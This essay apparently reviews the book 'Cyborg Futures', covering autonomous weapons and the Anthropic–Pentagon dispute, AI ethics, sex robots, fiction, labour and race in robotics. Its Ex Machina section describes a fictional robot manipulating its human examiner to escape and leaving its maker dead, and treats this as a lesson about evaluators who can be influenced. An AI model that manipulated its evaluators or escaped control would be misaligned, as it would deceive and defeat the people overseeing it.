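Scharre has since moved closer to his critic. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared flash wars to stock market flash crashes, but said that war has no equivalent to an exchange halting trading. He also said that software may learn to tell a rifle from a rake, but that whether a man with a rifle is an enemy depends on context, because civilians in some places carry rifles to protect themselves from bandits. In CNAS's *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024), he called for urgent international limits on autonomous weapons but doubted that a complete ban was realistic.

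Scharre's most direct answer to Crogan is in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026). As armies give machines more to do, he writes, people "will not be able to effectively supervise everything AI is doing" and will have to trust it. He recalls that in 2003 the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft with humans in the loop both times, partly because the operators did not understand what the automation was doing. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) similarly concludes that time pressure and people's tendency to defer to machines turn supervision into rubber-stamping. Scharre still wants the United States to adopt military AI faster while keeping it under human control, but he has not shown how to do both.

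Drone swarms have appeared more slowly than reports about them. *Achtung—Swarm!* (Bolen, 2025) observed that armies had used drones singly or in small groups, and Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the drones in Ukraine were mostly under remote control and did not really cooperate. According to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), cheap semi-autonomous drones were reshaping the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East by August 2026. American soldiers rehearsed a swarm flight at Fort Bragg that September. Swarms also still have advocates. *The Art of Swarming* (Jensen, 2026) argues that they can restore the advantage to the attacker and considers their use in Kaliningrad, the Baltics and the South China Sea.

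Armies have also adopted AI that has little to do with ant-like swarms. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two former Pentagon officials, explain that some militaries use software to find and recommend targets, which people then approve. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz worries less about killer drones than about generals who trust their dashboards too much. Crogan's argument about judgment may apply better to this software than to swarms, because an officer can keep the formal power to decide and still lose the habit of questioning what is on the screen.

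Crogan's term for the network behind such plans, "the military-industrial complex", includes universities. Suchman, who wrote chapter 3, later studied the universities' role with the computer scientists David Widder and Sireesh Gururaja, using Pentagon grant calls from 2007 to 2023. They found that even calls for "basic" research drew academics into serving military aims. The calls also tended to follow praise for recent progress with one remaining problem, which justified more funding. Scharre argues similarly in *The Coming Swarm*, conceding that AI will fall short of human intelligence in many ways while asking for an aggressive programme of experiments.

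Governments have made little progress on rules. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count midway through a conference in Geneva in November 2026. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that the 128 parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, who met at the conference, could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) gives a more hopeful account, but notes that countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, are reluctant.

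In the United States, the sharpest dispute has been between the Pentagon and its supplier Anthropic, which wanted to bar the use of Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The military had reportedly used Claude in strikes in Iran and Venezuela (WHYY, *AI and the future of warfare*). Officials promised to keep to lawful uses but would not accept limits set by a private company. They ended the contract, labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and made a deal with OpenAI. Anthropic sued in March 2026 (CNAS, *Anthropic-Pentagon Clash Spotlights the Role of AI in War*, 2026). In September, a federal appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October (Morse, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). A California court had meanwhile found that a parallel label, applied under a different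 law, was unconstitutional retaliation.

Horowitz and Kahn attribute part of the dispute to terminology, because Anthropic's "fully autonomous weapons" and the Pentagon's "autonomous weapon systems" do not cover the same things. They also doubt that large language models would add much to such weapons at present. Even so, the dispute was about the question Crogan raised, how far people may hand the decision to kill over to machines. A company and a defence ministry fought over it with very little public debate beforehand.

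### Richardson on ethics as a business

In chapter 6, Kathleen Richardson treats the ethics of AI as entangled with corporate interests, so a company that loses a military contract over its principles does not fit her argument easily. This account is based on the chapter's abstract, notes and reference list. Richardson asks why people turned to ethics, rather than another discipline, to deal with the problems of robots and AI. Her notes list professional codes, the Future of Life Institute (with a remark about Elon Musk's money), campaigns and European research projects. One of these projects, on robot therapy for autistic children, employed Richardson, so she has first-hand experience of the field.

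She argues that ethics is not a single, neutral body of knowledge, and that some of its traditions reproduce biases of class and sex. Her reference list includes Aristotle, Kant and Bentham, as well as Mary Wollstonecraft, Karl Marx and the psychologist Carol Gilligan. Gilligan argued in 1982 that researchers who measured moral maturity by reasoning about rules and rights undervalued care and relationships, and therefore many women's moral thinking.

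Richardson then makes the bolder claim that corporate and academic interest in robot ethics comes from a metaphysical project to redefine humans as equivalent to machines. She blames the appeal of this idea on mainstream philosophy's failure to absorb the perspectives of class and sex. Aristotle's *Politics*, which is on her list, calls a slave a living tool, which suggests how that failure and the idea's appeal might be connected. Philosophers who could class some people as equipment were badly placed to object when engineers began to describe everybody that way. Slaves, factory hands and many women had good reason to know the harm such a description does.

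The historical part of this argument is strong. Its description of AI ethics today is more doubtful, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the field has separate sections on bias and employment, and sex and class are central to both. The claim about motive is the weakest part, because fear of lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity would be enough to explain why companies hire ethicists, with no need for a theory of what a human being is.

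### The campaign against sex robots

Richardson started her campaign in 2015 because of her view of relationships. The chapter lists Martin Buber's *I and Thou*, which contrasts meeting another person as a "you" with using something as an "it". In a note, Richardson writes that sex includes another person and objects that advocates of sex robots treat masturbation as the same thing.

Richardson's 2015 position paper responded to David Levy, an AI researcher who had predicted love and sex with robots and used prostitution as a model for those relationships. Richardson regards prostitution as a relationship in which only the buyer counts as a person, since he can ignore what the seller feels. A robot built on that model would have no feelings, and she feared that its owners would extend the same attitude to women and children. Levy expected robots to reduce prostitution, but Richardson replied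 that new technology had so far helped the sex trade grow.

The philosophers John Danaher, Brian Earp and Anders Sandberg answered Richardson in 2017. They argued that the campaign's aims were unclear, that its main ethical objections were flawed, and that it would be hard to oppose all sex robots without a very conservative view of sex, which many of the campaign's supporters would reject. The computer scientist Kate Devlin objected that designers need not copy existing stereotypes. These replies are effective against a general ban, but less so against Richardson's narrower worry about machines that imitate a woman who cannot refuse. That worry depends partly on how users go on to treat other people, which researchers could study, but neither side had much evidence about it.

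David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology, challenges the line between people and machines. His essay *A Vindication of the Rights of Machines* (2014), which Richardson cites, takes its title from Wollstonecraft's book on the rights of woman. Gunkel points out that philosophers have repeatedly excluded beings from moral concern who later turned out to matter. He finds the usual tests, such as whether something can act morally or suffer, unreliable, and concludes that people can no longer simply leave machines out.

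Gunkel and Richardson therefore start from the same history of exclusion and reach opposite conclusions. That history should make people careful, but it can't show that machines are the next wrongly excluded group. Richardson also makes the political point that a robot has an owner, and whoever speaks for the robot's rights may really be speaking for the owner. Her point would not settle the matter if a machine could suffer, just as a farmer's ownership of cows doesn't settle whether they suffer.

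### Moral documents written by AI companies

By 2026 companies were writing ethical guidance for the machines themselves. Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution* in January and uses it to train Claude. In it, Anthropic explains the reasons for good conduct, keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases, and asks Claude to put human oversight first when aims conflict, because current models may have flawed values. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI organised its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

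Some of this fits Richardson's account well. Two firms have taken it on themselves to decide which moral ideas will guide systems that an enormous number of people use. Csernatoni (2026) observes in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* that AI companies keep considerable power to define the risks and the terms of their own scrutiny. None of OpenAI's five headings mentions class or sex, though they do include "care", a term Gilligan also uses.

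The supposed redefinition of the human is harder to find. OpenAI has the model serve what people value, which keeps people and machines distinct. Anthropic comes closer to what Richardson fears, because it leaves open whether Claude has some kind of consciousness or moral status. But it describes Claude as a new kind of entity and does not equate it with a person. One can take a machine's possible interests seriously and still think it is very unlike a human being.

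The Pentagon dispute also counts against the idea that company ethics only serves business, because Anthropic held to its limits after the government had made them expensive. A sceptic could reply that a public stand on principle attracts customers and staff, so the case is not decisive. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Like Richardson, the government evidently believed that whoever shapes a model's values holds real power.

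Her account would gain support if a company used its model's supposed moral status to escape liability or to resist an order to shut the model down. If firms let outsiders, including the workers who label their data, rewrite these documents in ways that went against the firms' commercial interests, that would be evidence against it.

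## The chapters on science fiction, labour and race

Richardson thinks robot builders have come to see humans as equivalent to machines. The last three chapters of *Cyborg Futures* examine the history of slavery and stories about artificial people as sources of this view. In chapter 7, Heffernan discusses Alex Garland's 2015 film *Ex Machina*. This account of her argument is based on her related articles and interviews, not on the chapter itself.

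### *Ex Machina* and fiction passed off as science

Nathan, the billionaire founder of a search-engine company, invites a young programmer called Caleb to his remote house to judge whether Ava, a robot Nathan keeps behind glass, is a true AI. Nikolchina explains in *Will You Stay Here?* that the hidden test is whether Caleb will fall for Ava and whether she can use him to escape. She succeeds, leaving Nathan dead and Caleb locked in.

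Heffernan thinks films like this belong to a circle in which scientists advise filmmakers and the films then inspire other scientists. An idea can go round this circle without anyone testing it. Her best-documented example, in *Orga is not Mecha*, is *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Stanley Kubrick consulted the mathematician I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Good had written that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. Kubrick came to believe that people would soon share the world with machines as intelligent and emotional as themselves, and he put one in the film, the murderous computer HAL. Fifty years later, researchers were still asking whether they could build a computer to match HAL.

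*Ex Machina* also had a scientific adviser, a professor at Imperial College London, according to Ratcliffe's *Artificial Intelligence with a Consciousness* (2015). Heffernan told Recursor.tv that she questioned what "getting the science right" could mean for a film that shows evolution as a straight line from humans to AI. She said evolutionary biologists, who picture evolution as a tree or a web, would call the straight line religion.

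She is right about the biology, and Long would agree with her. But in the film, the prediction that AIs will look back on humans as we look at fossils comes from Nathan, a drunken bully who locks up the AIs he makes. Garland gives the audience little reason to trust him, so treating his speech as the film's theory of evolution is a rather literal reading.

Heffernan also traces the fear of a machine takeover to a misreading of Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). In the novel, a nation destroys every machine invented in the previous 271 years in case machines evolve and take over. Its people spend several years arguing about whether a laundry mangle is too dangerous to keep. Butler later explained that he was illustrating a "specious misuse of analogy", a comparison that sounds convincing but is false. Alan Turing cited the novel in his 1951 warning about machines, and Heffernan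 concludes that Turing took Butler literally.

Turing borrowed the image from Butler, but he also gave his own reasons, writing that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Those reasons are no weaker because a comic novelist had the idea first. Heffernan shows where the image came from, but not that Turing's argument depends on it.

### What the industry gains

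In the abstract of *The Dangers of Mystifying Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2020), Heffernan writes that large technology companies have promised miracles while gathering wealth and power and restructuring labour. Stories help them do this, partly by serving as advertising. Boeing, General Electric and other firms supplied expertise and props for *2001* in return for product placements, and IBM withdrew its support when it heard that the film's computer was a killer. Stories also make products look inevitable. Heffernan told Johnston that the industry says the future has only one direction "and it is automated".

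She considers the most important benefit to be that a rogue machine draws attention away from its owners, though she doesn't think this is always a deliberate trick. In *Orga is not Mecha* she suggests that sincere believers can't face their guilt over what industry has done to the planet, so they displace it by imagining machines doing the same to them. She points out that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expects a superior intelligence to be manipulative because it will have learned that from people.

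The point about advertising is well supported. The psychological claim is much harder to test, because a person's denial of the guilt seems only to confirm it. The claim also doesn't settle whether the fear is reasonable.

### Ava and other female robots

Ava is a social robot, and Nathan made her young, female and attractive to Caleb in particular. Caleb comes to suspect that Nathan used his pornography searches to design her face, and Nathan more or less admits it. Nathan keeps earlier female models in cupboards, and another, Kyoko, serves his meals, sleeps with him and never speaks. These details combine two of the book's complaints. Heffernan objects to cute robots that collect their owners' data, and Richardson objects to machines that imitate a woman who cannot refuse.

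Heffernan's own clearest discussion of a female robot is of a scene in Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* A professor stabs the hand of Sheila, a robot secretary, and she shrieks. He tells her to undress, stops her, and then opens her face to show the metal frame underneath. Heffernan stresses that Sheila is only a machine and feels nothing, but allows that the film's robots can stand for people whom a richer class treats as less than human.

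Critics disagree about Ava along similar lines. *Robotic Pollocks in the Age of Amazon* sets out several readings of *Ex Machina*. In one, Ava justly resists the domestic role that men have forced on her, and in another she is an unfeeling automaton driven to preserve itself. Garland has accepted more than one reading as legitimate. In *What do sex robots want?*, DeFalco finds that real sex robots are remarkably conventional and reproduce a popular heterosexual ideal, whereas the film both uses and questions that ideal.

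This is awkward for Heffernan. If fiction should not be read literally, Ava represents women under men's control, and her escape is a liberation. But if the important point is that robots feel nothing, Caleb's sympathy is the mistake that gets him locked in. Garland's film works because an audience can accept both readings at once, but the second requires taking Ava seriously as a machine.

### Fiction as a way to examine risk

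Some roboticists defend the connection with fiction. The robot ethicist Alan Winfield calls robotics "a science born out of fiction" and sees both benefits and risks in that, as DeFalco reports in *Reading Robots*. One benefit is that stories let people think about a machine before anyone builds it, when the design is still easy to change.

*Ex Machina* is a good example. Caleb is supposed to examine Ava, but Ava notices his loneliness and uses it, so the examiner is the weak part of the test. Viewers can learn this without believing that Ava is conscious or that Garland can predict the future. This weakness exists in any test where the system being tested can influence the examiner. Nourbakhsh also uses fiction this way in *Robot Futures*, which, by Heffernan's account, imagines scenarios based on the state of the science.

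Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, is more sceptical. He accepts that science fiction can supply metaphors for thought experiments but argues that it can't supply valid forecasts, because its authors write drama for a popular audience. He adds that famous stories can make an idea seem established whether or not it is sound. A story can show how something might go wrong, but not how likely that is. Storytellers also prefer dangers they can turn into characters, so they are more likely to make a film about a scheming robot than about a program that wrongly rejects loan applications.

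Heffernan agrees with part of the defence. She writes that fiction "should be taken seriously" but not literally, and she uses Čapek and Spielberg to think about corporate power. She objects to using fiction in place of evidence. People who use stories well take questions from them and find the answers by other means. Heffernan is less willing than they are to include the question of whether a machine could really do what the story describes.

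### The two Rossums and the promise of plenty

In chapter 8, "Rossum's Mimesis", Jennifer Keating and Illah Nourbakhsh discuss the play that gave robots their name, Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*), first performed in 1921. This summary of their argument relies on the chapter's abstract and reference list. They describe robotics as pulled between mimesis, the copying of human mechanisms, and the aim of making something that goes far beyond its human creators, a hope often called the Singularity. They treat the elder and the younger Rossum as opposite poles in this conflict.

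In the play, the elder Rossum wants to dethrone God by making human beings, but produces only monsters that soon die. The younger is an engineer who wants cheap labour. As one character puts it, he "chucked everything not related to work", and so got rid of most of the human being. His robots are made of artificial flesh, not metal, and they sell extremely well.

The elder Rossum is a good example of the aim to imitate people, but the younger is a weaker example of the aim to surpass them, because he sets out to make something simpler than a person. In her reading of the play, Heffernan says he has no metaphysical ambitions. His robots surpass people only by an employer's standards, at least until they revolt. The comparison may be useful for that reason, since it raises the question of what a machine is supposed to be better at, and who decided. A single project can also have both aims,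 as when engineers train language models to imitate human writing and then try to make them exceed human ability.

Harry Domin, who runs the robot factory, promises that his products will end poverty. He says there will be "so much of everything" that nobody will have to work, and people will be free to perfect themselves. Keating and Nourbakhsh find striking parallels in Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil, who predicts the Singularity for 2045, also expects technology to free people from everyday needs and bring an age of leisure and plenty. Heffernan makes the same comparison with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in 2023 of "increasing abundance and turbocharging the economy".

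In Čapek's play, the robots produce the goods, and the factory's owners become immensely rich while workers lose their jobs. Governments buy robots as soldiers, people stop having children, and the robots finally kill almost everyone. Kurzweil answers some of these problems by expecting people to merge with their machines and improve along with them, whereas Domin's humans stay as they are and become useless. But merging doesn't settle who would own the machines, and Grba finds it hard to believe that technology companies would share their advantages with everybody else.

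Early evidence on jobs doesn't look much like either Domin's promise or Čapek's ending. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) studied American payroll records from late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to mid-2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones, even after the economists accounted for how individual firms were doing. Older workers in the same occupations did not see the same decline. The economists consider this consistent with an effect of AI but accept that other causes may have contributed.

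Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records. They found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users saved about 3% of their working time, or just over an hour in a 37-hour week. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI systems could do a day's programming on their own, so we can infer little from them about what happened later. The American figures are more worrying for anyone who expects plenty to reach everybody, because the young people in them seem to have missed out on jobs, not just drudgery.

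### Chude-Sokei on slaves, machines and persons

Chapter 9, "Race and Robotics", is probably by Louis Chude-Sokei. His essay *Machines and the Ethics of Miscegenation*, published by Glass Bead, covers the same subject and is the source used here. ("Miscegenation" is an old, hostile word for sex and marriage between races.)

He argues that stories of robot revolt grew out of real fears of slave uprisings, colonial resistance and workers' insurrections. One of his examples is Herman Melville's "The Bell-Tower" (1856), in which a mechanical servant kills the man who built it. The connection is now so familiar that writers make it without noticing. David Levy, whose predictions about sex with robots Richardson attacked, wrote that the arrival of lifelike robots would be as though "hordes of people" had emigrated from an unknown land. Levy later defended marriage to robots by citing the end of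 laws against interracial marriage. He presents those laws as based on the belief that some people were not fully human, so his comparison puts robots in the position where racists had put Black people.

Chude-Sokei then uses this history to challenge Kurzweil. Slaveholding societies treated Black people as tools without souls or intelligence, and later had to accept them as persons. Many white people dreaded that change much as people now dread intelligent machines. He concludes that "there is nothing singular about that singularity". He draws on Afrofuturism, a tradition in which Black artists and writers imagine the future from the experience of slavery and colonialism, and often treat the end of the world as something that has already happened.

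This is a sharp account of the social panic, but it doesn't answer Kurzweil's technical prediction. He predicts machines with abilities that nothing has had before, whereas emancipation gave legal recognition to abilities that enslaved people had always had. The comparison is also morally limited, because the enslaved were people all along, and nobody has shown that a robot is a person.

The essay is stronger on law. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution (1868) gave former slaves citizenship and equal protection. By 1882 lawyers for the Southern Pacific Railroad were arguing that its word "persons" also covered companies. In 1896 the Supreme Court approved racial segregation, while corporations went on to benefit from their new status. Chude-Sokei is right that a protection written for freed slaves became useful to railroads, but he overstates the case when he traces corporate personhood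 itself to the amendment, since companies had owned property and gone to court in their own names long before it.

That history makes him suspicious of "electronic personhood", a legal status for machines that the European Parliament has considered. He asks who is responsible when a program that discriminates against somebody is a legal person. Richardson's warning about the owner who speaks through the robot has a precedent here.

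### Do people see race in robots?

Bartneck, Yogeeswaran and colleagues (2018), in *Robots and racism*, tested this with a method psychologists had designed to study bias against people. Participants see a picture of someone for a split second and must shoot only if the person is armed. In earlier experiments, participants tended to shoot armed Black men faster than armed white men, and to take longer to hold fire when an unarmed man was Black than when he was white. Bartneck and colleagues added pictures of Nao, a small humanoid robot, in darker and lighter versions.

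Participants' reaction times showed the bias against both Black people and robots made to look Black. The Next Web (2019) reports that participants also shot harmless black robots more often than harmless white ones. When the researchers asked what race the robots were, participants were willing to answer and mostly gave the same answers.

Follow-up experiments in 2019 made the result harder to interpret. They suggested that the pictures of people had not simply primed participants to be biased against the robots, but the bias disappeared when the experimenters added brown robots to the black and white ones. Perhaps people tend to sort robots into two races when a test has only two colours, and adding a third colour stops them. Split-second reactions in a shooting game are also very different from how a patient treats a robot nurse. In *Do robots have race?* (2019), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher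 at Monash University who co-wrote the 2018 study, counts it among only a small number of papers on the subject.

### Sparrow's dilemma for designers

In *Robotics has a race problem*, Sparrow (2019) examined pictures of 125 humanoid robots from research laboratories around the world. Of these, 61 were entirely white, 21 almost entirely white and eight mostly white. Only three were mainly black or brown, and the rest were silver, grey or brightly coloured. He concludes that people would probably see between 66% and 72% of them as racially White.

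Sparrow argues that designers' intentions don't decide how other people see a robot, even if the designers chose white plastic to look clean and modern. He adds that the link between whiteness and purity has its own racial history. He also relies on a common view in philosophy that race consists in how people classify and treat one another. In that sense, a robot has a race if people treat it according to a racial category.

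Sparrow's percentages need some care, because he counted the colours of robots and didn't ask anyone what race they saw. He accepts that people buy white washing machines without thinking of them as White. The shooting experiments suggest that a humanoid body makes a difference, but not that it does so for two robots in three.

If he is broadly right, designers have no comfortable choice. A range of robots that all look White leaves out much of the public, and some people may trust the machines less, as in Sparrow's example of a White police robot patrolling a Black neighbourhood. Yet social robots exist to take orders, so a Black or brown one may look like a slave or servant. In 1930 the American manufacturer Westinghouse deliberately built such a robot, "Rastus", with black rubber skin and caricatured features, and showed it off as a servant. The sociologist Simone Browne has argued that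 Rastus reassured white factory workers that they would keep their racial privilege even if robots threatened their jobs.

Sparrow suggests making robots blue or green, or giving them bodies that don't look human. He is not sure colour alone would work because, drawing on Chude-Sokei's book *The Sound of Culture*, he warns that people may read any non-white robot in a serving role as Black or brown. A robot that looks like a machine is the safer option, but it lacks much of the body language that makes social robots easy to deal with. Its designer would still have to choose a voice, and Sparrow notes that an accent can be enough to suggest a race.
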